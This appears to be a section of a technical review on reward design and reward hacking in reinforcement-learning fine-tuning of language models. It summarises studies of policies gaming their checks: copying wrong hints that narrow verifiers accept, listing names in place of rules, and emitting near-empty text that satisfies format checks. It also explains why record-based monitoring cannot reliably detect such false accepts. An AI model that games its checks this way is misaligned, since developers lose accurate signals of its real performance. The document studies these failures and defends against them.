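Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight does not reduce its effect on GRPO's advantages when none of the sampled answers is correct. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem. None is correct and three are short. The rewards are 0.1 for the short answers and 0 for the rest, so GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

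If one of the five long answers is correct instead, the weight works as intended, and the correct answer gets +2.61 while the short wrong ones get −0.17. So a small weight keeps correctness dominant only in groups that contain a correct answer, and on the hardest prompts most groups contain none. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for training without an answer key, where the main reward is for agreeing with the majority of the group. When all the answers agree, even on a wrong answer, the small auxiliary term alone determines the advantages.

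Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight has to be in the simplified model with incompatible rewards. For an unnormalised policy gradient, the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight must be less than ρ. The table shows the corresponding limits for GRPO with groups of eight.

| ρ | Limit, starting with 85% on the primary action | Limit, starting with 60% on the auxiliary action |
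|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | No safe weight found |

When ρ is 0.2 or lower, even a ratio of 0.001 fails from the more favourable start. Training data mix easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the takeover, but every run ended with almost only negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when the model was trained on correctness alone. The negative-answer reward didn't take over in the 4-billion-parameter model when correctness had a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward 0.1, probably because this model became good at the problems sooner, so more of its groups contained a correct answer. With the same weights, however, the brevity reward did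 take over.

The algorithm matters here, unlike with the plain sum. In the simplified model, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are safe without normalisation whenever ρ is above 1/9. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments don't show whether a small weight would work with it.

### Trust-anchored gating

Trust-anchored gating treats one reward as the anchor and pays the others only when a response earns it. With one auxiliary reward, the training reward is

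primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, which Li and colleagues used, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. A short wrong answer always has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. If no answer in the group is correct, all rewards are 0 and the policy doesn't change.

In the simplified model, gating makes GRPO converge to the primary action from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. The experiments were also fairly insensitive to λ. As λ varied between 0.25 and 4, the smaller model's accuracy with the brevity reward stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% when correctness was the only reward. When Li and colleagues combined correctness with both brevity and negative answers on the larger model, accuracy was 45.2% with gating and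 1.8% with summing the rewards.

Other work supports the basic idea. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that a length reward gave higher accuracy and shorter output when it applied only to correct answers than when it applied to all answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a similar restriction for search agents, so that bonuses for citing evidence or keeping costs down count only when the answer is right.

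### Choosing the anchor by drift

A developer who knows which reward matters most can make it the anchor. For other cases, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measuring how far each copy has moved from the original, and choosing the reward that caused the least movement. They reason that a shortcut usually takes the policy far from its normal behaviour.

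They measure how far training moves the model with the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the trained model. The forward divergence averages over responses from the original model, which almost never include the shortcut. Suppose training shifts 5% of the probability to a response that the original model would write once in a million attempts. The forward divergence is then 0.05 and the reverse divergence is 0.49. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the forward divergence would stay at 0.05, but the reverse divergence would rise to 0.84.

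Dividing by the number of tokens makes short and long answers comparable. By this measure, the auxiliary rewards moved the Qwen3 models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test selected correctness in all eight comparisons. With the forward divergence, the test would have selected brevity over correctness for the larger model.

Those eight comparisons all use auxiliary rewards that Li and colleagues designed with an easy shortcut. They acknowledge that little drift doesn't prove that a reward is trustworthy. A reward for giving any answer at all, for example, would hardly move a policy that already gives one, so it would become the anchor under this test. Nearly every response would then pass the gate, and the remaining rewards would again be combined in a plain sum.

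### Where gating falls short

The gate doesn't reward short wrong answers, but training with it still produced many more of them. They made up about 8% of the larger model's answers after correctness-only training and 37% after training with the gate. Apparently, when the policy learns to be brief on problems it can solve, the habit carries over to the ones it gets wrong.

The gate can also penalise correct answers. Suppose a group of eight has three short correct answers, three long correct answers and two wrong ones. With λ = 1, the average reward is 0.56, so the long correct answers, at 0.5, get a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty on correct answers lowers a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, had this problem while training a 10-billion-parameter model. Long correct solutions got a negative advantage once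 more than two thirds of a group was correct, and a one-line limit on the calculation fixed it.

When every answer in a group is correct, λ cancels just as a small weight does on hard prompts, and brevity alone determines the advantages. *CONCUR* (2026) examined a training run with gated rewards on several tasks and found that, by the end, all responses had the maximum primary reward in 16% of the maths groups. The developer intended the reward to favour the shorter of two correct answers, but enough of this pressure can make answers too short to solve harder problems.

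In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy collapse when only correct answers earned a brevity bonus. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps and tested it on 500 competition problems, where the untrained model scored 88.8%. One run ended at 84.4% with less than half the tokens, but a second run with a different random seed fell to 59.6%. When they added a length term for wrong answers, with a weight of only 0.01, accuracy was 65.8%.

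Lee and colleagues conclude that length signals on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse. This is plausible, but they ran each nonzero weight only once, and one of the two runs without the term also collapsed. Their formula as printed also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while they assume the opposite in their explanation. They argue that all-or-nothing length rewards are immune, yet the 200-token brevity reward in the experiments by Li and colleagues was all-or-nothing.

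Correctness in all these maths experiments is either 0 or 1, so a gate can open when the answer is correct. Many other rewards are continuous, such as a reward model's score for helpfulness, and have no such obvious threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested giving a length bonus only above a chosen score and found that several thresholds led to lower task rewards and overly short responses. Multiplying the score by the length term worked better. Trust-anchored gating also uses multiplication, so it would extend naturally to continuous rewards, but Li and colleagues' proofs and experiments cover only rewards of 0 and 1 with a single primary objective.

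## When the checker accepts violations

Trust-anchored gating gives the extra rewards only for a correct answer, but during training an answer counts as correct if the verifier accepts it. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts therefore receives the extra rewards too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on such verdicts, often with GRPO.

A false accept is a response that passes the check but fails the task. For example, a program can pass every test and still give wrong results on untested inputs. It can also delete the user's files despite a ban on doing so, and still earn full reward because no test checks the files.

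### Equal reward, unequal growth

Suppose a group of eight has four correct answers, two false accepts and two rejected answers. GRPO gives all six accepted answers an advantage of +0.58 and the two rejected ones −1.73, so the update treats the correct answers and the false accepts alike. At the KL-penalised optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so one might expect the share of false accepts among accepted answers to stay the same.

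Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why it can grow anyway. In their simplest example, the policy has an adjustable score for each of three responses, of which one is correct, one is a false accept and one is rejected. A policy-gradient step raises each accepted response's score in proportion to its current probability. If the correct response has a probability of 20% and the false accept 40%, the false accept's score rises twice as fast, and its lead keeps widening as long as the policy produces rejected responses. If the correct response had been more probable than the false accept, it would have pulled ahead instead.

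In a neural network, the responses share weights, so the outcome also depends on how they are related. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average changes of weights that make correct answers, false accepts and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of false accepts among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

They call the first term leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour false accepts over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases as false accepts become more common. In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and the second term is 2q, so the share of false accepts grows only if it is already above half. If leakage is positive, the share of false accepts grows however rare they are.

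A growing share of false accepts among accepted answers doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct answers, because the acceptance rate may rise fast enough to compensate. In simulations with small policies, correctness improved throughout when false accepts made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

The condition applies to an exact policy gradient on a reward of 0 or 1, without group normalisation, so the growth isn't specific to GRPO. GRPO also gives a rare success a large advantage, and a single false accept in a group gets the same advantage as a single correct answer would.

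### Copying a wrong hint

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where they knew every right answer. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false accept.

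The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% ended in a wrong digit. Then, with each of five random seeds, they ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds of 16 responses. On test prompts, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five runs. With a second mixture of demonstrations, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

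This is reward gaming by the narrow test, and the effect is much larger than would be expected from equal rewards. False accepts made up 56% of accepted answers at the start. If that share had stayed the same, correctness would have risen to about 44%.

The demonstrations may explain the difference, though Moya and colleagues didn't test this. They made the failing demonstrations by changing the last digit of a correct answer, so a demonstration that began correctly passed only 43% of the time, while a copied hint always passed. Because GRPO credits the opening digits with the result of the whole response, starting to copy earned more reward on average than starting to solve, even though a finished copy and a finished correct answer earned the same.

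Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy, so the experiment shows how quickly GRPO can amplify a false accept that the policy already produces, but it shows little about how a policy finds one. In 2026, Khalifa and colleagues published Countdown-Code, a testbed for separating the reward a model earns from its success at the task. According to Moya and colleagues, it also showed that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning.

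### Two runs with the same record

A training record contains the prompts, the responses, the verifier's verdicts and everything computed from them, such as probabilities and gradients. Two versions of a training run can produce identical records even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. If the verdicts and random draws are the same, the policy writes the same responses and receives the same updates in both versions. An alarm computed from the record therefore goes off in both or in neither.

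The same argument applies to identifying the wrong answers once someone knows they exist. Two versions can swap the labels, so that the correct answers in one are the false accepts in the other. An adjustment that suppresses the false accepts in the first version then suppresses the correct answers in the second. Moya and colleagues conclude that no correction based on the record alone, including regularisation such as a penalty on large policy changes, can guarantee fewer false accepts without losing correct answers.

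These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness. The paper acknowledges that they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. The record includes the responses, and a person who knew the task would notice the copied hints after reading a few dozen of them. The result applies most directly to automatic monitoring that uses no knowledge of the task beyond the verifier's, such as a plot of reward, KL divergence and response length.

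### Corrections from audited samples

The missing information has to come from outside the verifier. In the correction that Moya and colleagues propose, an audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Each round of training then adds four steps:

1. Audit each accepted response with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
2. From the audited false accepts, estimate h, the change of weights that would make false accepts more likely. With one response in four audited, each audited false accept counts four times.
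3. Estimate g, the change of weights that would raise acceptance.
4. Remove from h the part that points along g, and subtract the rest from the GRPO update.

The fourth step protects the correct answers. Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1). Acceptance is the sum of correct answers and false accepts, so the gradient for correct answers is g − h = (2, −1). Subtracting h itself would lower false accepts at a rate of 2, but also lower correct answers at a rate of 1. Removing the part of h along g, which is (1, 0), leaves (0, 1). Subtracting that instead lowers false accepts and raises correct answers, both at a rate of 1, so acceptance doesn't change.

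The table shows test results for the digit task, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting the rest of h | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, subtracting the rest of h | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

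Most of the improvement came from the audits. Removing the part of h along g made training faster, with 85.0% of answers correct after five rounds against 65.6%, but it gave no advantage by the end. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average.

The language-model runs don't include the simplest use of an audit, which is to change the reward from 1 to 0 when the audit finds a false accept. They therefore can't show whether the weight correction is worth its extra complexity. The audits also had no errors, because the right answers were known. If real auditors consistently overlook one kind of violation, the correction won't directly discourage it.

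### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a false accept that nobody had introduced on purpose. In each task, the model is given descriptions of several trains and told which ones travel east. It has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list gets every given direction right, but it isn't a rule and can't be used to predict the direction of a new train.

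A check that only compares the predicted directions with the true ones accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. Their alternative, isomorphic verification, renames all the trains and cars before checking the answer, while leaving properties such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut.

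Both checks were run on answers to 1,000 tasks. The table covers eight of the sixteen model settings. The training methods of the OpenAI models are only presumed.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Tasks solved with a rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Yes | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Yes | 55% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 47% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 39% | 13 |
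| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 45% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 47% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 32% | 0 |

Only models trained with RLVR took the shortcut, and in several settings they didn't take it at all. Shortcuts were concentrated on the harder tasks. GPT-5 nano took none on the easiest quarter of tasks and 184 on the hardest quarter, where it found a valid rule only 3% of the time.

Finished models differ in more than whether they were trained with RLVR, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with extensional verification and the other with isomorphic verification. In the extensional run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10.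 In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero.

There was only one run with each verifier, so it's hard to say how often this would happen, but the gap is large and the verifier was the only planned difference between the runs. The run also shows, as the digit task couldn't, that a model can learn the shortcut without being taught it beforehand. The remedy worked because the researchers knew that a real rule must still hold when the trains are renamed. Renaming them wouldn't catch a rule that was valid but broke some other requirement.

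### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against assuming that every false accept will lead to collapse. The study used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 more tests per task. Many wrong programs pass the original tests. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the sample, the analysis and the size of effect that would count as harm for the main comparison.

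Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra ones. Zhang then used the extra tests to score the trained models on 292 held-out tasks. Models trained on the original tests received 8.4 points more training reward but scored only 0.2 points lower on the held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5.

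The false accepts didn't become more common either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, about the same share as among the untrained model's passing programs. Their share barely changed even though, in 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false accept, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong answers. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, though for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the test couldn't rule out a rise of about four points.

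The share rose to 98% on the digit task but stayed flat here. Zhang's evidence suggests this is because training selected among mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it a new way to pass the checker. On the task with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. This explanation is consistent with the growth condition. If wrong programs look like slightly failed attempts at right ones, nearly the same weight changes make both more likely, so s_H − s_G is small and neither term has much effect. A copied hint or a list of names is a distinct way of answering, which the policy can learn separately. This explanation is an inference from two papers, neither of which tested it.

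According to Zhang, earlier work on noisy verifiers found that RLVR tolerates random flips in up to 15% of verdicts, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false accepts caused anything from a lower performance plateau to a collapse, depending on their pattern.

Zhang acknowledges that the null result has limits. It covers only average performance, in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but a second model showed the opposite. The stricter tests were also faulty. When Zhang examined all 2,821 false accepts from the main runs, only 48% were actually wrong programs (confidence interval 36% to 61%). In much of the rest, the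 extra tests had rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

A violation rate that stays flat can still be unacceptable if the rule is a hard constraint. A policy that keeps breaking the rule in 15% of its rewarded answers has not become worse, but it is far from full compliance, and the verifier's rewards will never reduce that rate.

### Finding the leaks before training

A developer can estimate before training which tasks will produce false accepts. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the fraction that failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false accepts during training. On the training tasks flagged as leaky by this measure, 46% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have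 removed about half of the false accepts.

The estimate requires a second, stricter set of tests, and a developer who has one could train on it instead. A developer without one can use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers by generating answers known to be wrong and recording which ones the verifier accepts.

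Ray built flawed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, which accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, respectively. Stricter versions accepted none. These results mainly confirm that the planted flaws worked as intended, since Ray wrote both versions and designed the wrong answers around the flaws. Adding the checks one at a time was more informative. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. For tool calls, the biggest drop, from 75% to 37%, came from checking the values passed to the tool as well as the format of the call.

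An existing open-source verifier, math-verify, also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the right number but lacked the final-answer line that Ray's standard required, so whether they count as wrong depends on the standard. Ray did not train a language model, and the paper's simple search procedures chose from a fixed list of answers. Fuzzing can also find only the kinds of error that someone thought to generate.

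### Grading with a rubric

For tasks such as medical advice, no program can check the answer, so developers have a language model grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria. A bad answer can then be accepted because the grader misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 workshop study. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three frontier models from different families grade the answers again.

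With weak graders, the training reward rose a great deal, but the other judges didn't confirm the gains. The graders often gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, merely implied the required content or mentioned a loosely related topic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that on the medical task, wrongly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria under the weak grader. Strong graders showed no such trend.

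Better grading didn't solve the second problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even with a strong grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained policies gave more complete answers, but those answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the improvement was on criteria that reward the presence of something. A ban requires something to be absent, so a rubric of this kind gives no credit for obeying it, and every additional sentence is another chance to break it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, but they haven't tested this. Their judges were also language models, which may miss the same faults as the graders.

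The study also describes a measure that uses the policy's own log-probabilities and needs no verifier. It tracked the independent judges' scores and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped improving the policy. This is consistent with the proof about identical records, which rules out a guarantee for every task but allows a signal that works on some.

The time a policy takes to exploit a grader's weakness varies widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with known biases planted in the grader. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A few hundred steps without visible exploitation are therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

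### Meeting the format and skipping the answer

Users often leave obvious requirements unstated. For example, a user who asks for an answer without commas still wants an answer. IFTrain, a widely used training set for following instructions, adds format constraints like this one to ordinary requests, and a program checks whether each response meets them. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with GRPO. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every stated constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it addressed the request.

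By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, and the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of all responses had fewer than 30 words but still scored at least 0.8. Some consisted of little more than the required words, and others of empty headings or one repeated phrase. Short text has fewer places to break a format rule, so leaving out the answer made the reward easier to get.

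The alternative, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a given topic and attaches each constraint to a particular section. Alongside the format checks, a language model judges whether the section covers the required content. When Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on this data, the median response length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no response was both short and high-scoring.

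That 0% is partly due to the task, because a document with several required sections can hardly score well in under 30 words. The two data sets also cover different topics. A version of LIFT-Train without sections allows a fairer comparison, because its prompts look much like IFTrain's. It produced no collapse in length either, so Goldstein and colleagues credit the judged content rather than attaching constraints to sections. IFTrain's developers had noticed the problem and added a general quality score to counter it, but the run that collapsed used only the format checks.

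On two outside tests of instruction-following, training on IFTrain lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, while training on LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These differences are small compared with the change in length. On IFBench, which uses similar format checks, IFTrain raised the score by 16 points, so a developer looking only at IFBench would have seen a large improvement.

When the reward includes the duty to answer, enforcing that duty depends on the judge. Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 305 responses. People had marked 78 of them as failing the criterion, and the judge accepted 45 of those. When given the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68, so attaching constraints to sections makes the check stricter. The policy didn't learn to exploit the remaining errors within 390 steps, but more than half of the failures in that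 sample would still have earned the reward.

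## How much is due to the algorithm

A leaky test or a careless grader would give any training method misleading scores. The standard definition of reward hacking, which Li and colleagues restate, doesn't depend on the training algorithm. On this view, DPO and GRPO may appear in so many reports of reward gaming simply because many developers use them.

The opposing view is that the two methods add faults. DPO's loss can move probability to responses that appear in none of the preference pairs, and GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight on a constraint. Both views can be right, because a flawed reward gives the policy something to exploit, and the algorithm affects how quickly and how far it does so. An experiment has to keep the reward fixed and change the algorithm to separate the two effects. The 2026 incidents in which frontier agents broke rules are not evidence about either method,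 because they don't include such a comparison.

### One reward, several online algorithms

A loophole in the reward remains when the algorithm changes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) for its main training runs. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In these runs and in a repeat with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward rose as the model began to exploit the loophole, and so did a score that indicates how little reasoning the model needs to earn its reward. On the driving task described earlier, the model trained using PPO with the all-or-nothing reward also performed worse than the supervised model.

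The algorithm can still affect how much gaming occurs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward with a deliberately extreme loophole. GRPO was the most consistently stable, although its hacking rate was 48% to 53%. It was far more robust than the other two at 2 billion parameters, but at 8 billion DAPO did about as well as GRPO, and RLOO did much worse than both.

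According to the paper, GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. This is compatible with the earlier finding that GRPO amplifies a rare exploit, because the effect depends on the size of the exploit's reward. Suppose one response in a group of eight finds an exploit and the other seven receive a reward of 0. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 10, while RLOO gives it +1 or +10 respectively. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore strengthens an exploit with a small reward and weakens one with a very large reward.

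DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't explain why GRPO did better than DAPO at the smaller size. Learning speed may be part of the reason. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, RLOO reached a high reward first, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. If all three runs stop after the same number of steps, the slowest will look the most robust, even if it would have learned the same exploit with more training.

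*ProRetrieval* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write search programs, found the opposite ranking. On e-commerce searches, GRPO and DAPO reached nearly the same peak, 0.809 and 0.808. GRPO's performance started to decline after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO's held steady. The paper reports that the GRPO policy had found degenerate programs that were syntactically valid but exploited loopholes in the reward. On email searches, both methods converged smoothly by step 843.

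*ProRetrieval*'s explanation for DAPO's stability is doubtful. It credits asymmetric clipping with limiting positive updates, but asymmetric clipping raises the upper limit, so a successful response can gain more probability from one batch. It also credits dynamic sampling, DAPO's replacement of uniform groups, which may have helped, though a fall in performance could also come from ordinary instability. The two papers are stronger evidence that the ranking depends on the task and the reward than that GRPO is especially safe or unsafe.

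### Short answers under a weak KL penalty

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, used all three methods to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO's accuracy was best at moderate KL penalty weights of 0.0075 and 0.01, and clearly worse at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. As the weight decreased, GRPO's answers became shorter, and some contained no reasoning but still earned a positive reward.

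Lian calls this reward hacking and blames GRPO's division by response length, an explanation that fits the Dr. GRPO results. DAPO, which weights all tokens in a group equally, also produced longer answers than GRPO in Lian's runs. But DAPO's answers were noticeably shorter with groups of two and no KL penalty than with larger groups or with the penalty, so length depends on more than how the loss weights tokens.

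DAPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does, so Lian is wrong to say that it gives finer feedback at each step of an answer.

The short answers count as reward gaming only if the developer wanted reasoning as well as a correct equation, since the reward left reasoning out. According to Lian, giving more weight to the required format countered the problem. The paper doesn't report how many answers lacked reasoning. It also varied the KL weight only for GRPO, so it can't show whether PPO would have shortened its answers under the same conditions.

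GRPO did not appear to do unusual damage to performance on other tests. On grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), the original model scored 48.4%, PPO 50.3%, GRPO 50.8% and DAPO without dynamic sampling 53.3%. The sampling error on each figure is about 1.4 percentage points, so the PPO and GRPO scores are indistinguishable. All three methods also improved on the original model in the other three tests, which covered competition maths, general reasoning and professional knowledge.

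### DPO trained on a reward model's choices

DPO is harder to include in such a comparison because it learns from pairs of responses and can't use a score directly. But GRPO also uses only the ranking when a group has two responses, because its normalisation cancels the size of the reward gap. Lian cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who interpret GRPO as a form of contrastive learning related to DPO. The main remaining differences are that GRPO keeps sampling new responses, and that DPO's updates on a pair shrink as the gap in implicit reward widens.

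A fair test would use the same reward model to rank pairs for DPO and to score responses for GRPO, then count violations under both. Existing comparisons mostly measure quality. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 40.3% for DPO and 41.9% for GRPO with a reward model, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The DPO run used no reward model, so the two runs differ in training signal as well as algorithm.

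Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked directly for reward hacking in DPO. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored these along with the original preferred response. The highest-scoring response became the new preferred response for a round of DPO. The resulting model then generated the candidates for a second round, which used the same reward model.

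After both rounds, the same reward model scored the policy's best response out of eight higher than ordinary DPO's on 58.6% of held-out prompts. Kim and colleagues ran four outside tests to check whether this gain was real.

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
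| One round with the reward model's choices | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Two rounds | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

They conclude that there is "no consistent evidence of reward hacking" and that performance remained largely stable. This is mostly fair for the first round, since the maths and instruction-following scores didn't fall and the policy showed nothing like the collapse seen in some GRPO runs.

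The second round looks less stable. The IFEval score fell by 7.6 percentage points, which is more than sampling error would normally explain. Of the four tests, IFEval comes closest to measuring rule-following, because it checks explicit requirements such as a maximum length. The policy earned a higher reward-model score while breaking more instructions, which resembles mild reward gaming. The drop could also be a side effect of repeated DPO training. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't report the same tests for two rounds of training on pairs chosen some other way.

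The study shows that DPO can train on a reward model's choices without obvious collapse. But choosing the best of about 17 responses twice puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model than hundreds of GRPO updates, so the result doesn't show that DPO is safer under equal pressure.

### Does cautious DPO make later training safer?

Developers often use DPO first and then continue training online. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that policies trained with a high β in the DPO stage exploit a reward model more afterwards. One might expect them to exploit it less, because a high β is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference during DPO.

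The experiment used three copies of Qwen3-14B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback with β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, and three small reward models trained on resampled versions of the same kind of preference data. Each DPO policy then answered GSM8K problems, and online training raised its average score from the three reward models. The true reward was the share of correct answers, which training never used.

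Sahoo and colleagues measured hacking by dividing the reward-model score and accuracy by their values at the start of online training, then subtracting the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. If the score rises by 50% and accuracy by 10%, this "Goodhart gap" is 0.4. They then added up only the positive gaps over the whole run.

| β during DPO | Total of positive gaps | Average disagreement between reward models |
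|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The total rises with β, but the way the paper calculates the gap makes the comparison unreliable. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which a starting accuracy of zero would explain. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and a later accuracy of 36% divided by that number is about 3 million. If this is what happened, almost any correct answer made the gap hugely negative, and it was then excluded from the total. The low-β run could therefore look safest because its starting accuracy happened to be zero.

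The paper's interpretation of the gap's sign is also wrong. By its definition, a negative gap means that the reward-model score has grown less than accuracy, relative to where each started, but the paper says the mostly negative gaps show the reward models overestimating true performance.

The online stage also differed between the three policies, because Sahoo and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the DPO policy in proportion to β. The measure starts after DPO, so it misses any exploitation during DPO. A low-β policy may already have learned during DPO what the reward models score highly, leaving it less to gain online. That would produce a similar ranking even if the high-β policy ended up no worse, though the paper doesn't test this.

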